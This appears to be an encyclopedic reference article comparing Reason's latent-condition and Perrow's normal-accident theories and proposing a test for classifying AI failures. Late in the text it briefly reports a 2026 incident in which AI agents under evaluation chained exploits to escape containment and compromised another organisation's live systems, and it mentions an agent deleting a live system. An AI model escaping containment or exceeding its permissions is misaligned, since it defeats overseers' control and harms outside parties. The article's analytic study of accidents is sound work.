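# Classifying documented AI failures as latent-condition accidents or system accidents

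## Two accounts of how accidents happen

Accident theory is the study of why carefully designed, tested and supervised systems still cause harm. Two of its best-known accounts took shape after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, traced accidents mainly to weaknesses left in the system by decisions that designers, managers and regulators had made long before. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, argued that some systems are so intricate and fast that small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, however hard everyone tries to be safe.

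Investigators face the same choice when an AI system causes harm. They may find that someone approved bad data or cut a test short, or that parts which each worked as intended interacted badly. The documented AI failures of 2013 to 2026 include a fatal car crash, faulty decisions by government software and coding tools that destroyed their users' data. The question is whether these cases, taken together, favour Reason's account or Perrow's. The answer may depend on who investigated. A public inquiry can demand memos, so it will tend to find decisions, while a log of service outages records which parts failed and when, but little about who decided what. Opacity makes trained models harder to investigate, because even the developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour from its parameters or training history.

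### What developers decide before a model fails

A hypothetical lender wants software to approve or refuse loans. Its developers first collect data, in this case several years of old applications with a record of who repaid. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an application into a score, until the scores match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model applies. The developers then test the model on applications they kept out of training, because a good result on the training records proves little. At deployment, they connect it to real applicants. Someone must set the score below which an application fails, and someone must decide whether a loan officer sees the refusals before they go out. Monitoring then means watching the live results for signs that the model no longer works as it did in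 the tests.

Chatbots and AI agents go through the same stages with far more data. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can take actions with software tools as well as produce text. Deploying an agent includes choosing its permissions, such as whether it may delete files.

An upstream decision is a choice about data, training, testing, staffing, permissions or release that identifiable people made before the failure. An example is "The head of lending approved the data in March without a test." The description "The model was biased" doesn't qualify because it doesn't identify a choice or who made it.

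An AI incident is an event in which the output, action or breakdown of an AI system harms someone or contributes to harm. Harm includes injury, lost money, lost data, a false accusation of fraud and the loss of a service that people rely on. A bad laboratory result is not an incident, though it may help to explain one. Collections of incidents commonly include government decision software that follows fixed rules and involves no training. These cases are useful for comparison because an investigator can read the rules. Many collections also list deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice, but this is more a crime than an accident, and neither Reason nor Perrow set out to explain it.

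### Reason: latent conditions and failed defences

In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) looked beyond the crew members who left the doors open to the conditions that contributed to the accident. The crew was overworked and understaffed, and management was pressing hard for punctual docking at Dover. The ship also sat nose-down that day because of an unusually high tide and an unsuitable berth.

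Leaving the doors open was an active failure, meaning an error or breakdown at the point of operation with an almost immediate effect. The thin staffing was a latent condition, meaning a weakness that results from an earlier decision in design, management or regulation and lies dormant until something triggers it. In 1990 Reason called these weaknesses "latent failures". "Latent condition" is the better term because the decisions behind them may be mistaken but need not be, as Reason (2000) pointed out in *Human error*; a sensible cost saving can also create a weakness.

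Defences such as tests, alarms, human checks and permission limits stand between a hazard and its victims. Reason pictured them as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that spot. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up. Active failures make holes that are usually short-lived. Latent conditions make holes that last, such as an alarm nobody trusts, and they also make active failures more likely by leaving staff tired, rushed or poorly trained. Each cause of an accident is therefore necessary, but none is enough on its own.

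An investigator who accepts this picture spends less time on who blundered and more on how and why each defence failed. Reason supported the shift with figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, which had analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants and assigned them 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52 per cent of the causes and design deficiencies 33 per cent. Yet Reason reckoned that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of the total, and that most of the rest went back to maintenance or management. The operators' share depends a good deal on how a coder assigns causes. The 8 per cent matches one sub-category, failure to follow procedures, which was 16 per cent of the human performance problems. Lack of knowledge or training was another 18 per cent, and holding operators responsible for that as well would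 roughly double their share.

Now suppose the lender buys income figures from a new supplier. An analyst warns in writing that the supplier seems to enter the income of seasonal workers as zero once the season ends. Nobody tests the source, and the head of lending, who has a launch date to meet, approves it anyway. Nothing goes wrong over the summer. In November the figures for farm and hotel workers drop to zero, and the model refuses several hundred people who could have repaid. The test used applications from the old data source, so it could not have shown the fault. A loan officer is supposed to check refusals, but ninety arrive each day and the officer confirms most of them unread. Monitoring tracks the refusal rate for all applicants together, which hardly changes.

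On Reason's account, this ignored-warning case is a latent-condition accident, one explained mainly by identifiable upstream decisions that weakened the defences. The approval in the spring is the latent condition, and the end of the season is the trigger. The officer's unread confirmations are active failures. The model's wrong refusals are also active failures if the term, which Reason meant for people, can cover a breakdown at the point of operation that is not anyone's slip.

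Reason compared latent failures to pathogens resident in a body, but he conceded that the terms of the comparison were still unacceptably vague. He added that the idea would be worth little if investigators could find the pathogens only by working backwards from an accident. A determined search after a disaster will turn up weaknesses in any organisation. The analyst's memo matters so much in the loan case because its date shows that someone saw the weakness while there was still time to repair it.

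### Perrow: interactions that nobody anticipated

Perrow started from the system and asked how its parts affect one another. Linear interactions follow an expected order, and operators can see what has gone wrong. Complex interactions are unplanned and hard to see at the time, a property called interactive complexity. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his own theory, gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage of the process to warm an earlier or later one. Shared supplies, feedback loops and instruments that show the state of the plant only indirectly have a similar effect.

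His other axis is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, the order of steps is fixed, and there is little spare time, stock or staff to interrupt the sequence. A loosely coupled system leaves room to wait, substitute or do things another way.

The two axes give four quadrants. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so engineers can understand why it is failing and still be unable to stop it. An assembly line is also linear, but Perrow's chart places it among the loosely coupled systems, which tolerate delay. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its parts affect each other in unexpected ways, but another teacher can take a class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, the combination in which Perrow expected system accidents. He thought better organisation could not easily prevent them. Unexpected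 interactions require staff on the spot who are free to act on what they see, whereas tight coupling requires fast orders from a centre that sees the whole system, and an organisation can hardly be run both ways at once.

Perrow therefore distinguished two kinds of accident. In a component-failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an expected sequence. In a system accident, which he also called a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. "Normal" here means inherent in the system, not frequent. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a survey of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains why standard risk analysis handles component failures better. An analyst can examine how each part might fail, one at a time, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to examine them the same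 way. A system with 100 parts has 100 single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

The lender can also have this kind of accident. In the same week, three of its teams each make a change. The web team lets applicants who link a bank account leave the income box blank, because the model can read their income from the account. The data team starts saving blanks as zeros, which affects nobody when the team tests it, because the old form did not accept blanks. The lending team lets the software send the lowest-scoring refusals automatically, after a year in which loan officers agreed with every such refusal.

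Each team tested its own change and correctly found it harmless. Any two of the changes are also harmless together. If blanks were not converted to zeros, the model would read the linked account. If refusals were not automatic, an officer would notice the account and correct the score. With the old form, there would be no blanks to convert. With all three changes in place, the software within seconds refuses everyone who left the box empty and reports the refusals to a credit bureau, where other lenders see them.

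This three-updates case has both of Perrow's features, an interaction that nobody anticipated and coupling too tight for anyone to intervene. Strictly, nothing in it failed before the end, but SINTEF notes that side effects in a complex system can arise from events that nobody would call failures. The ignored-warning case, by contrast, is a component-failure accident in Perrow's terms, because one part was faulty and the analyst had predicted the result.

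Perrow defined system accidents narrowly. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) describes a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" but failures still combine and cascade. Perrow therefore excluded Fukushima, where the utility had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He had already excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, three disasters that Reason used to illustrate latent failures, so the two men hardly disagree on the most famous cases. Perrow also thought component-failure accidents were far more common than system accidents. If AI systems behave at all like industrial ones, a record made up mostly of bad decisions and failed parts would fit his account, and a large share of system accidents would be surprising.

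### Where the accounts overlap, and what depends on the choice

The two accounts address somewhat different questions, so one accident can fit both. Reason described accidents as unforeseen combinations of factors, and he cited Perrow for the view that complex, tightly coupled systems hold more latent failures. SINTEF distinguishes Reason's organisational accidents by how many people and units contributed, and Perrow's system accidents by the number of failures and the degree of surprise. Its example is a head-on train collision at Åsta in Norway. Several units of the railway had contributed to the collision, which made it an organisational accident. SINTEF did not consider it a clear system accident, because a similar collision had occurred in 1975 and several people had warned of another.

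System accidents can also be read as latent-condition accidents, and this overlap is harder to resolve. In the three-updates case, a follower of Reason could argue that the lender's lack of a rule requiring teams to test their changes together was a latent condition. The argument has some force, because one test of the whole system at the end of the week would have covered the combination that occurred. But the test would have caught the fault only if the test file contained an applicant with a linked account and an empty income box, and no such applicant could have existed a week earlier. Someone looking for a missing rule can find one behind almost any system accident, so a usable sorting test needs a threshold for how specific an upstream decision must be to count as a latent condition.

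Perrow made a related complaint that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them without visiting the plants that had both and ran safely. Other lenders, likewise, may have bought untested data without coming to harm. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* makes the more general point that the assumptions in an accident model shape the procedure of an analysis and, through it, the results.

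The choice matters because the two accounts suggest different remedies. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even when swatted. He recommended building better defences and draining the swamps where they breed, by which he meant fixing latent conditions. For the lender, that would mean testing every new data source, giving the analyst the power to delay a launch, and reducing the number of refusals one officer has to check.

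Perrow's remedies change the system itself. He favoured modular designs, in which a failure in one unit does not spread to the next. The lender could release one change at a time, or hold refusals for a day before sending them to the credit bureau. Perrow thought society should sharply scale back or abandon any system that can be neither simplified nor loosened and could kill hundreds of people in one accident. A loan model falls well short of that condition. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, which argues for a different systems approach, calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic about what safety work can achieve.

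Misclassifying an accident in either direction can lead to the wrong fix. If the lender treats the ignored-warning case as a system accident, it may redesign its software without changing the management and deadlines that led it to override the analyst. If it treats the three-updates case as a lapse in checking, it will probably add another check, giving the next update one more part to interact with. SINTEF warns that automatic safeguards can themselves make a system more complex and harder to operate.

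## A test for sorting an incident

After an accident, the lender has to work out from its own records which kind of accident it had. Neither Reason nor Perrow published a procedure for this, so the test below is this reference's own construction from their two theories. Nobody has validated it, and two people who apply it to the same incident may well disagree. It has five questions:

1. Can an investigator name a specific upstream decision that weakened the system?
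2. Was there a documented warning before the event?
3. Would the weakness have caused harm in ordinary operation, or only in combination with other failures?
4. Could the people operating the system understand what was happening at the time?
5. Was there time and slack to intervene?

For short, these are the decision, warning, combination, understanding and slack questions.

### What counts as an answer

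A decision is specific enough if it has an author, a rough date and an alternative the author could have chosen. The head of lending's approval of the untested income data qualifies. The lender's lack of a rule about joint testing does not, unless someone proposed the rule and a manager turned it down.

A warning counts if someone wrote it down before the event, described the weakness that later caused the harm, and got it to a person who could have acted. The analyst's memo about seasonal workers counts, but a complaint that the company tests too little would not, because someone could make it before almost any accident. Failing to find a warning is weaker evidence than finding one, since few organisations publish their internal memos.

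The combination question separates Perrow's two kinds of accident. "Ordinary operation" means the system as it usually ran, including any defences that had already decayed. The loan officer was confirming most refusals without reading them, so the faulty income data were enough to do harm, whereas the three updates could do harm only when all three were combined. However, Perrow (1981) allowed in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that a normal accident may have a single source, as long as that source leads to further events that nobody anticipated.

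The understanding question is about interactive complexity as operators experience it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999), his book on the theory, Perrow wrote that interactions in complex industrial, space and military systems are generally "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". Sometimes nobody can see them, and sometimes people see them and don't believe them. If an AI agent was running with nobody watching, the question is whether a competent person with access to the available screens and logs could have worked out what was happening.

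Encyclopedia.com's article *Normal Accidents* points out that interacting failures do not make a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem before it becomes critical. Such slack is therefore evidence against a system accident, but its absence is much weaker evidence for one, because linear systems such as dams can also be tightly coupled.

### Four verdicts

An incident is a latent-condition accident if a specific upstream decision weakened the defences and the harm followed in a way that someone had warned of or that ordinary operation would have caused. It is a system accident if the harm required a combination of events that nobody had warned of, that the operators could not understand in time, and that they had too little slack to stop.

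In a mixed case, the harm required both an unanticipated combination and a weakness that someone accepted despite a warning or an obvious danger. If an employee had warned the lending team before the three updates that automatic refusals would leave nobody to catch a data error, the team's decision to go ahead would have made the system accident a mixed case. A decision alone is not enough, because the three-updates case already contains three specific decisions, one for each team, and is still a system accident. This rule is stricter than Reason's, who accepted that a sensible decision can create a latent condition. If every sensible decision counted, hardly any incidents would be classified as system accidents.

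A case is undetermined if the available evidence fits both accounts equally well. This usually happens because outsiders cannot answer the warning question or the combination question. If nobody investigated a question, an analyst should record the answer as missing rather than "no".

### Why a named decision proves little

Somebody designed every artefact, so an investigator who looks for upstream decisions will nearly always find some. This is true even of the cases Perrow chose to illustrate unanticipated interactions. In one case from *Normal Accidents*, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be beside the pump room. Oil seeped in, leaked from there into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew had no way of knowing that a slight jar had connected these parts of the ship. Yet an investigator could easily blame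 whoever put the wreck in the wrong place on some of the charts, or whoever tied open a fire door.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the answer if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators can name an upstream decision after 98 of every 100 latent-condition accidents and 90 of every 100 system accidents. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. An analyst who was 50 per cent confident that an incident was a latent-condition accident would become 52 per cent confident after learning that investigators could name such a decision.

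The warning question can distinguish the two kinds of accident much better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators find a warning that meets the threshold after 60 of every 100 latent-condition accidents and 10 of every 100 system accidents. The ratio is 6, so finding such a warning raises the analyst's confidence that an incident was a latent-condition accident from 50 to 86 per cent. But if any worried memo counts, investigators might find one after 95 of every 100 latent-condition accidents and 85 of every 100 system accidents. The ratio then drops to about 1.12, hardly better than for the decision question.

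Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable after it has happened, pushes investigators towards the looser standard. Perrow described a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal safety inspectors declared very safe. After an accident there, they came back, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. The same bias affects how investigators judge operators, because breaking a procedure goes unnoticed when it works and is called an error only when it fails.

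Perrow called the warnings of a normal accident "socially constructed". He thought investigators search the evidence until they find something that can pass for an unheeded warning. Some warnings are real, though, such as the analyst's memo in the loan case, which predicted the failure, its cause and roughly its date. Perrow's argument is still a reason to compare a warning with the other messages the same manager received that month, and to ask whether a manager who didn't know the outcome would have given it priority.

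### Three Mile Island

Perrow built his theory on Three Mile Island, so it is a good case for trying the test. The reactor in Unit 2 used pressurised water to carry heat away from its core. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and the water began to escape. Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace it. The operators saw the level rising in the pressuriser, a vessel that controls the pressure, and cut the pumps back, because letting the vessel fill can seriously damage the plant. The rising level was misleading. Water in the core was turning to steam, and more than half of the core melted.

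Upstream decisions are easy to find. The valve had failed once before in the same unit, and a signal was then added to the control room to help the operators check it. To save money, the signal was designed to show only whether the valve had received a command to open or close, not whether it had moved. On the day of the accident, it indicated that the valve was closed when it was open.

The warnings were unusually specific. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the pumps. The plant was running at about 9 per cent of capacity, and they found the open valve before it damaged the core. Kelley, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, investigated and wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn every plant with this equipment. His superior, Dunn, kept pressing for action, but the memo stalled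 in the customer services division. When a colleague caught the responsible manager at the water cooler, the manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off, and the colleague could not tell what he meant.

Another engineer, Michelson of the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately described much the same sequence in a report that reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. Neither warning reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

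Perrow told this story himself and still called the accident unpreventable. He pointed out that Babcock & Wilcox had held the memo back because some of its experts feared that leaving the pumps on would overfill the pressuriser. The company sent out the new instructions after the accident, but within months they proved dangerous at another plant and were replaced with instructions closer to the old ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was receiving about 2,000 reports of significant events a year and had no reasonable system for analysing them. These facts weaken the case that the warnings made the accident preventable, but don't refute it. The right response to a stuck valve was in dispute, but Kelley and Michelson had both seen that the pressuriser could mislead operators into leaving the core short of water.

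On the combination question, the evidence supports Perrow's view. He counted four interacting failures, any one of which the plant would have handled easily. Three had happened before, and the other was the failure of a newly installed safety device.

The understanding question gives the same result. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the core. They had to switch off alarms because so many were sounding, and at one point the computer printout ran an hour and a half behind. Even the builder's experts at the site found the event mysterious.

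Slack is harder to judge. The steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in some other designs. But the accident went on for hours, so there was time to limit the damage if anyone had understood what was happening. The person whose insight saved the rest of the core arrived about two hours after the accident began.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001) that, contrary to Perrow, Three Mile Island was not a normal accident even in Perrow's sense and that management failures readily explain it. He preferred a general account that traces major accidents to such failures, especially failures to pass on information. He also thought that Perrow's theory came from a wish to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that the management account shifts blame equally well.

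Much of the disagreement between Hopkins and Perrow is about who must have foreseen an interaction for it to count as anticipated. If it is enough that any engineer in the industry has described it, Hopkins has the better case. Perrow was thinking of the control room operators, who had acted as they were trained to and had never heard of Kelley or Michelson.

The test makes Three Mile Island a mixed case. Babcock & Wilcox failed to act on a specific warning, which left the operators with the wrong training. But the warnings, as Perrow describes them, were about the valve and the pumps, not the full set of failures the operators faced that morning. Davis-Besse is the main reason to doubt this classification. If the same sequence would have melted the core there at full power, the other failures at Three Mile Island were not needed, and it should be called a latent-condition accident.

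*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also treats the two kinds of explanation as compatible. It describes a plant where staff improvised workarounds for small anomalies until the workarounds became standard practice, and it calls its reading complementary to Perrow's.

### Vague terms and rare accidents

In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins argued that the theory's concepts were too poorly defined for anyone to be sure which accidents it covered, and that it applied to only a very small category anyway. He also thought it was wrong in some crucial respects and of very little use for policy.

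Perrow's writing supports the charge of vagueness. In 1981 he used "tightly coupled" to mean "highly interactive", although he later made them separate axes of his chart. In *Normal Accidents* he treated complexity as a matter of degree and said simple, linear interactions predominate in every system. Whether a system counts as complex therefore depends on where the analyst draws the line.

Defenders of the theory can answer that its terms are measurable. Perrow cited Wolf and Berniker (1999), who he thought had measured complexity and coupling effectively in chemical plants and supported the theory. Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) kept the coupling axis in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator. But they replaced interactive complexity with "tractability", roughly how well people can describe and control a system, and so in effect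 conceded about half of Hopkins's point.

Another reply was to add to the theory. Perrow welcomed Scott Sagan's research on accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, which gave more weight to group interests and the limits of human reasoning. Hopkins objected that such additions replace the theory instead of extending it. His objection is reasonable, because if rivalry between departments explains why nobody acted on a warning, there is less left to explain by complexity and coupling. The blog post *Normal incidents* (Surfing Complexity, 2023) reports that newer theories have superseded Perrow's, but describes the idea of a normal incident as still useful.

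Perrow largely agreed with his critic about the small number of accidents. *Normal Accidents* describes system accidents as "uncommon, even rare", and adds that their rarity is not very reassuring if they can produce catastrophes. In 1981, however, he had described normal accidents as "infrequent, but far from rare" and expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years.

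Perrow also narrowed his definition of a system accident. In 1981 he thought that the sloppy state of the equipment at Three Mile Island was fairly normal for complex industrial systems and did not rule out calling the event a system accident. Twenty years later he wrote that in the quintessential system accident no one had done anything seriously wrong, and by 2012 his definition required everyone to be trying very hard to be safe. Three Mile Island seems not to meet that condition, because Perrow conceded that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard. He argued that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had, but that is a claim about the plant's design, and the history of one accident can't settle it.

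Requiring that everyone tried hard also makes the classification depend on what investigators learn about management. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Perrow (2011) linked the Fukushima disaster to "normal" accidents. Perrow excluded it a year later, after the utility had admitted its failings, although nothing about the reactors had changed. The test avoids some of this instability by omitting that requirement. If people were careless and an unanticipated interaction was also necessary, the incident is a mixed case.

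If system accidents are rare, an incident that needed a combination of failures can still be more likely to be a latent-condition accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of every 1,000 accidents are latent-condition accidents and 100 are system accidents, and that the harm arose only from a combination of failures in 20 per cent of the latent-condition accidents and 90 per cent of the system accidents. That makes 180 latent-condition accidents and 90 system accidents, so the odds are two to one in favour of a latent-condition accident. The analyst needs the answers to the warning, understanding and slack questions to shift those odds.

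Finding that most AI failures were latent-condition accidents would therefore not refute Perrow. Better evidence against him would be a group of complex, tightly coupled systems that ran for decades under careful management without a system accident, or proof that system accidents are as common in simple, loosely coupled systems. A collection of incidents can't provide the first kind, because it leaves out the systems that ran safely.

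### What investigators look for

The verdict also depends on the investigators' method. In 2009 Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined several accident investigation manuals and found that all of them relied on what they called complex linear models, a family that includes Reason's Swiss cheese model. The manuals directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions it started with, a principle they called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find".

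The study examined the manuals' instructions, not accidents that several teams had investigated by different methods, so it doesn't show how often a different manual would have changed a verdict. It does suggest that such manuals favour verdicts of latent conditions, because they give investigators a procedure for finding latent conditions and no comparable one for showing that an interaction was unforeseeable. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, has published a similar warning that the models behind accident analysis are rarely visible or explicitly recognised.

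Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022), in *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*, cite recent research on organisations with excellent safety records and large safety departments, such as air navigation services. It shows that everyday work pressures affect investigations there even when investigators use advanced methods. An earlier paper, *What you find is not always what you fix*, describes cognitive and political biases that also influence which remedies investigators recommend after identifying the causes.

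Perrow thought that owners would most like to call an accident unique, a freak event for which nobody is liable. If that fails, they call it discrete, meaning that one part or one person failed and the fault is now fixed. Babcock & Wilcox made the second claim after Three Mile Island, blaming a valve and the operators. An AI company could make either claim, so its statement that nobody could have foreseen a failure, or that it has fixed a bug, is not enough to classify the incident as a system accident or a component failure. To assess either claim, an analyst needs to know who investigated, whether they had access to internal messages from before the event, and whether they tried to reproduce the failure while changing one part at a time.

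## Arguments that machine-learning systems are prone to system accidents

Perrow based his theory on reactors, tankers and chemical plants. Since 2018, several researchers have argued that AI systems belong, or will soon belong, in the same quadrant of his chart as nuclear power because they are complex and tightly coupled. Others trace software failures to the organisations that build and buy the software. Neither argument can establish how a particular incident happened. But if the first group is right, system accidents should make up a larger share of AI failures than Perrow expected them to make up of industrial failures.

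### Opacity and speed

The legal scholar Maas made an early version of the argument in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), suggesting that many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. His first reason was opacity. Nobody can formally prove how a trained network will behave, and after a failure the operators may be unable to tell whether a faulty sensor, biased training data or an attacker caused it. Opacity also hides near misses. Two aircraft that almost collide leave a radar record, but it may be unclear what a near-accident in an AI system would look like. This makes documented warnings harder to use for classifying failures. In either kind of accident, investigators may find none because nobody could have recognised an earlier near miss.

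Maas's second reason was speed. Software that trades shares or defends a computer network can act before a supervisor notices an error. Like SINTEF, he warned that automatic safeguards make a system more complex. They can also fail unnoticed, and operators who trust them may take more risks.

He made two exceptions. When a court uses a biased algorithm to help with sentencing, people act slowly enough for someone to spot the error. In healthcare and transport, everyone has an interest in safety and may share lessons. He thought neither exception applied on a battlefield, where opponents try to deceive each other's systems and the faster side has the advantage. His argument is therefore much stronger for competitive uses of AI than for a benefits office. Even the exception for slow decisions depends on people using the time they have, and the loan officer who confirmed refusals without reading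 them did not use it.

Chan (2021) also applied Perrow's theory to AI in the workshop paper *Loss of control*. According to *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023), Chan pointed out that a model can perform poorly and cause harm when real data differ from its training data.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, used the theory to rate AI systems by how tightly the AI is coupled to other parts and how complex the interactions are. A system with high coupling and complex interactions gets the worst rating, "catastrophic", while a system with only one of the two gets "medium". They also ask how long an output takes to have an effect, how much of the system's state operators can see, how often anyone checks it, and how easily they can correct a fault. These ratings largely overlap with the understanding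 and slack questions. An analyst can assign them before anything has gone wrong, which reduces the influence of hindsight.

The method didn't work very well for a robot vacuum cleaner. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that even a malicious person controlling its movements could do only about $200 of damage. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. They also conceded that the difference between linear and complex interactions is subjective, because a process that baffles a novice can look simple to an experienced operator. Hopkins's complaint about vague terms therefore applies to their ratings too.

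Their paper also describes a failure caused by adaptation itself. Adaptive controllers, which caused unexpected trouble in the 1970s and 1980s, keep updating their estimates of how the plant they control behaves. While a plant ran steadily, its signals varied too little to keep the estimates accurate, so the estimates drifted until the controller suddenly began to oscillate, even though no part had broken. The oscillation produced the varied signals that the controller needed, the estimates recovered, and the plant settled. Designers could not predict the problem because it appeared only when the controller was running a real plant.

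### AI on Perrow's diagram

Bianchi and colleagues added two points to Perrow's diagram, one for the AI of the time and one for future models. They described existing AI as complex but "not tightly coupled", more like a university than a nuclear plant, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected coupling to tighten as developers connected models to each other and to other systems, and concluded that a normal accident would eventually happen.

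Their evidence for complexity included the size of language models such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and changes in machine translation. Older translation programs worked in stages, such as labelling the parts of speech and then finding equivalent words, and developers could check the output of each stage. A single neural network now does the whole job, without separate stages to check. But a large or opaque system isn't necessarily interactively complex. Replacing several stages with one network makes errors harder to locate, but it also leaves fewer separate parts to interact. Whether translation became more complex in Perrow's sense depends on whether an analyst counts the network as one part or as billions.

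The word "coupling" causes more confusion because it is defined in different ways. Perrow came to use it to mean a lack of time and slack. Bianchi and colleagues defined it as how far components are connected and depend on each other, which is closer to how software engineers use the word. A standalone model that trades shares in milliseconds is loosely coupled by their definition but tightly coupled by Perrow's. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between Bianchi and colleagues and Maas, who had written five years earlier that many AI applications were already tightly coupled.

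They also proposed two factors that Perrow's diagram lacks, availability and incompleteness. Few people can build a reactor, but almost anyone can obtain and run a model, so failures can start anywhere. Incompleteness means that a model works only up to a certain accuracy and may fail in a new setting. They asked whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time.

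Wide availability and a known error rate both make harm more likely, but they are weak evidence for system accidents. Availability increases accidents of every kind, although it also lets outside users combine models in ways that no developer planned. Errors at a known rate are expected, unlike the unanticipated interactions that cause system accidents. A company that releases a model after finding that it fails one time in five has made an upstream decision despite a known risk.

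The paper's everyday examples don't fit Perrow's definition well either. In one, a child asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a song and got pornography. If Alexa misheard the request, that was a component failure. In another, children used Alexa to order toys without their parents' knowledge. Alexa apparently carried out the order correctly but lacked a defence, such as asking an adult to confirm the purchase. Bianchi and colleagues themselves recommended a confirmation screen for any self-driving car that takes instructions through a language model.

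AI agents have since weakened the claim that AI is loosely coupled. A person reads an ordinary chatbot's text and decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's output can be a command that runs at once, with the result fed into the model's next input. Developers also chain agents together, with one planning a task and others carrying it out. These changes add connections and leave people less time to intervene, so coupling is tighter by either definition. Barkett and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on an incident in July 2026, in which agents under evaluation chained several exploits to escape containment and compromised another organisation's live systems.

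People still choose how tightly to couple an agent. An article on AIhub argues that when a machine "decides" to delete a live system, the decision follows from permissions a person defined, training a person designed and a deployment a person authorised. Identifying these human decisions doesn't make a failure a latent-condition accident, but it suggests looking for a warning in whatever people wrote about the agent's permissions before granting them.

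### How improving one model can make another worse

The arguments from Perrow's diagram do little to explain how harmless parts combine to do harm. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described the engineering in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on experience at Google. Technical debt is a programmers' term for the extra work that moving quickly now creates later. Taking it on can be sensible, but someone eventually has to tidy the code or write better tests. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning adds forms of debt that are harder to detect, because they lie in the connections between data, models and other software rather than in any particular line of code.

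The basic problem is entanglement. A model weighs its inputs together, so changing one input can alter the importance of all the others. The paper's slogan, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", also applies to training settings and data selection. In traditional software, by contrast, programmers can isolate a module and change its internals without affecting the rest.

Correction cascades make entanglement worse. A cascade begins when a team has a model for one problem, needs to solve a slightly different one, and trains a second model to adjust the first one's output. Someone may then train a third model on top of the second. Eventually, improving any one model can make the whole system worse.

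Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender's income model overlooks cash earnings and so estimates everyone's income 20 per cent too low. A customer who earns $2,500 a month appears to earn $2,000. A second model sets the largest monthly repayment each customer can afford, which in the lender's records is 20 per cent of true income, or $500 for this customer. The second model is trained on the first model's estimates instead of true incomes, so it learns to set the limit at 25 per cent of the estimate (0.25 × $2,000 = $500). The repayment limit is correct even though the income estimate is wrong.

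The income team then finds data on cash earnings and halves its model's error, which raises the estimate to $2,250. The repayment limit becomes 0.25 × $2,250 = $562.50, which is 12.5 per cent too high. If the team removes the error completely, the limit becomes $625, or 25 per cent too high. The income model does better in every test while the lender offers people loans they can't afford. Retraining the second model on the new estimates would lower its share to 20 per cent, but its owners would first have to learn that the estimates had changed.

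The repayment model's team may never hear about a change to the income model. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, perhaps by reading a log file. Engineers working to a deadline take whichever signal is most convenient. If the repayment model is an undeclared consumer, the income team doesn't know there is anyone to warn.

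An unstable data dependency is a related weakness, in which a model relies on an input whose behaviour changes over time, often because another team controls it. In the paper's example, which is close to the lender's problem, a silent update corrects a badly calibrated input, and a model that had adapted to the old errors suddenly starts making mistakes. A team can protect itself by using a frozen copy of the input until it has checked the new version, but then it has to maintain several versions and may be working with stale data.

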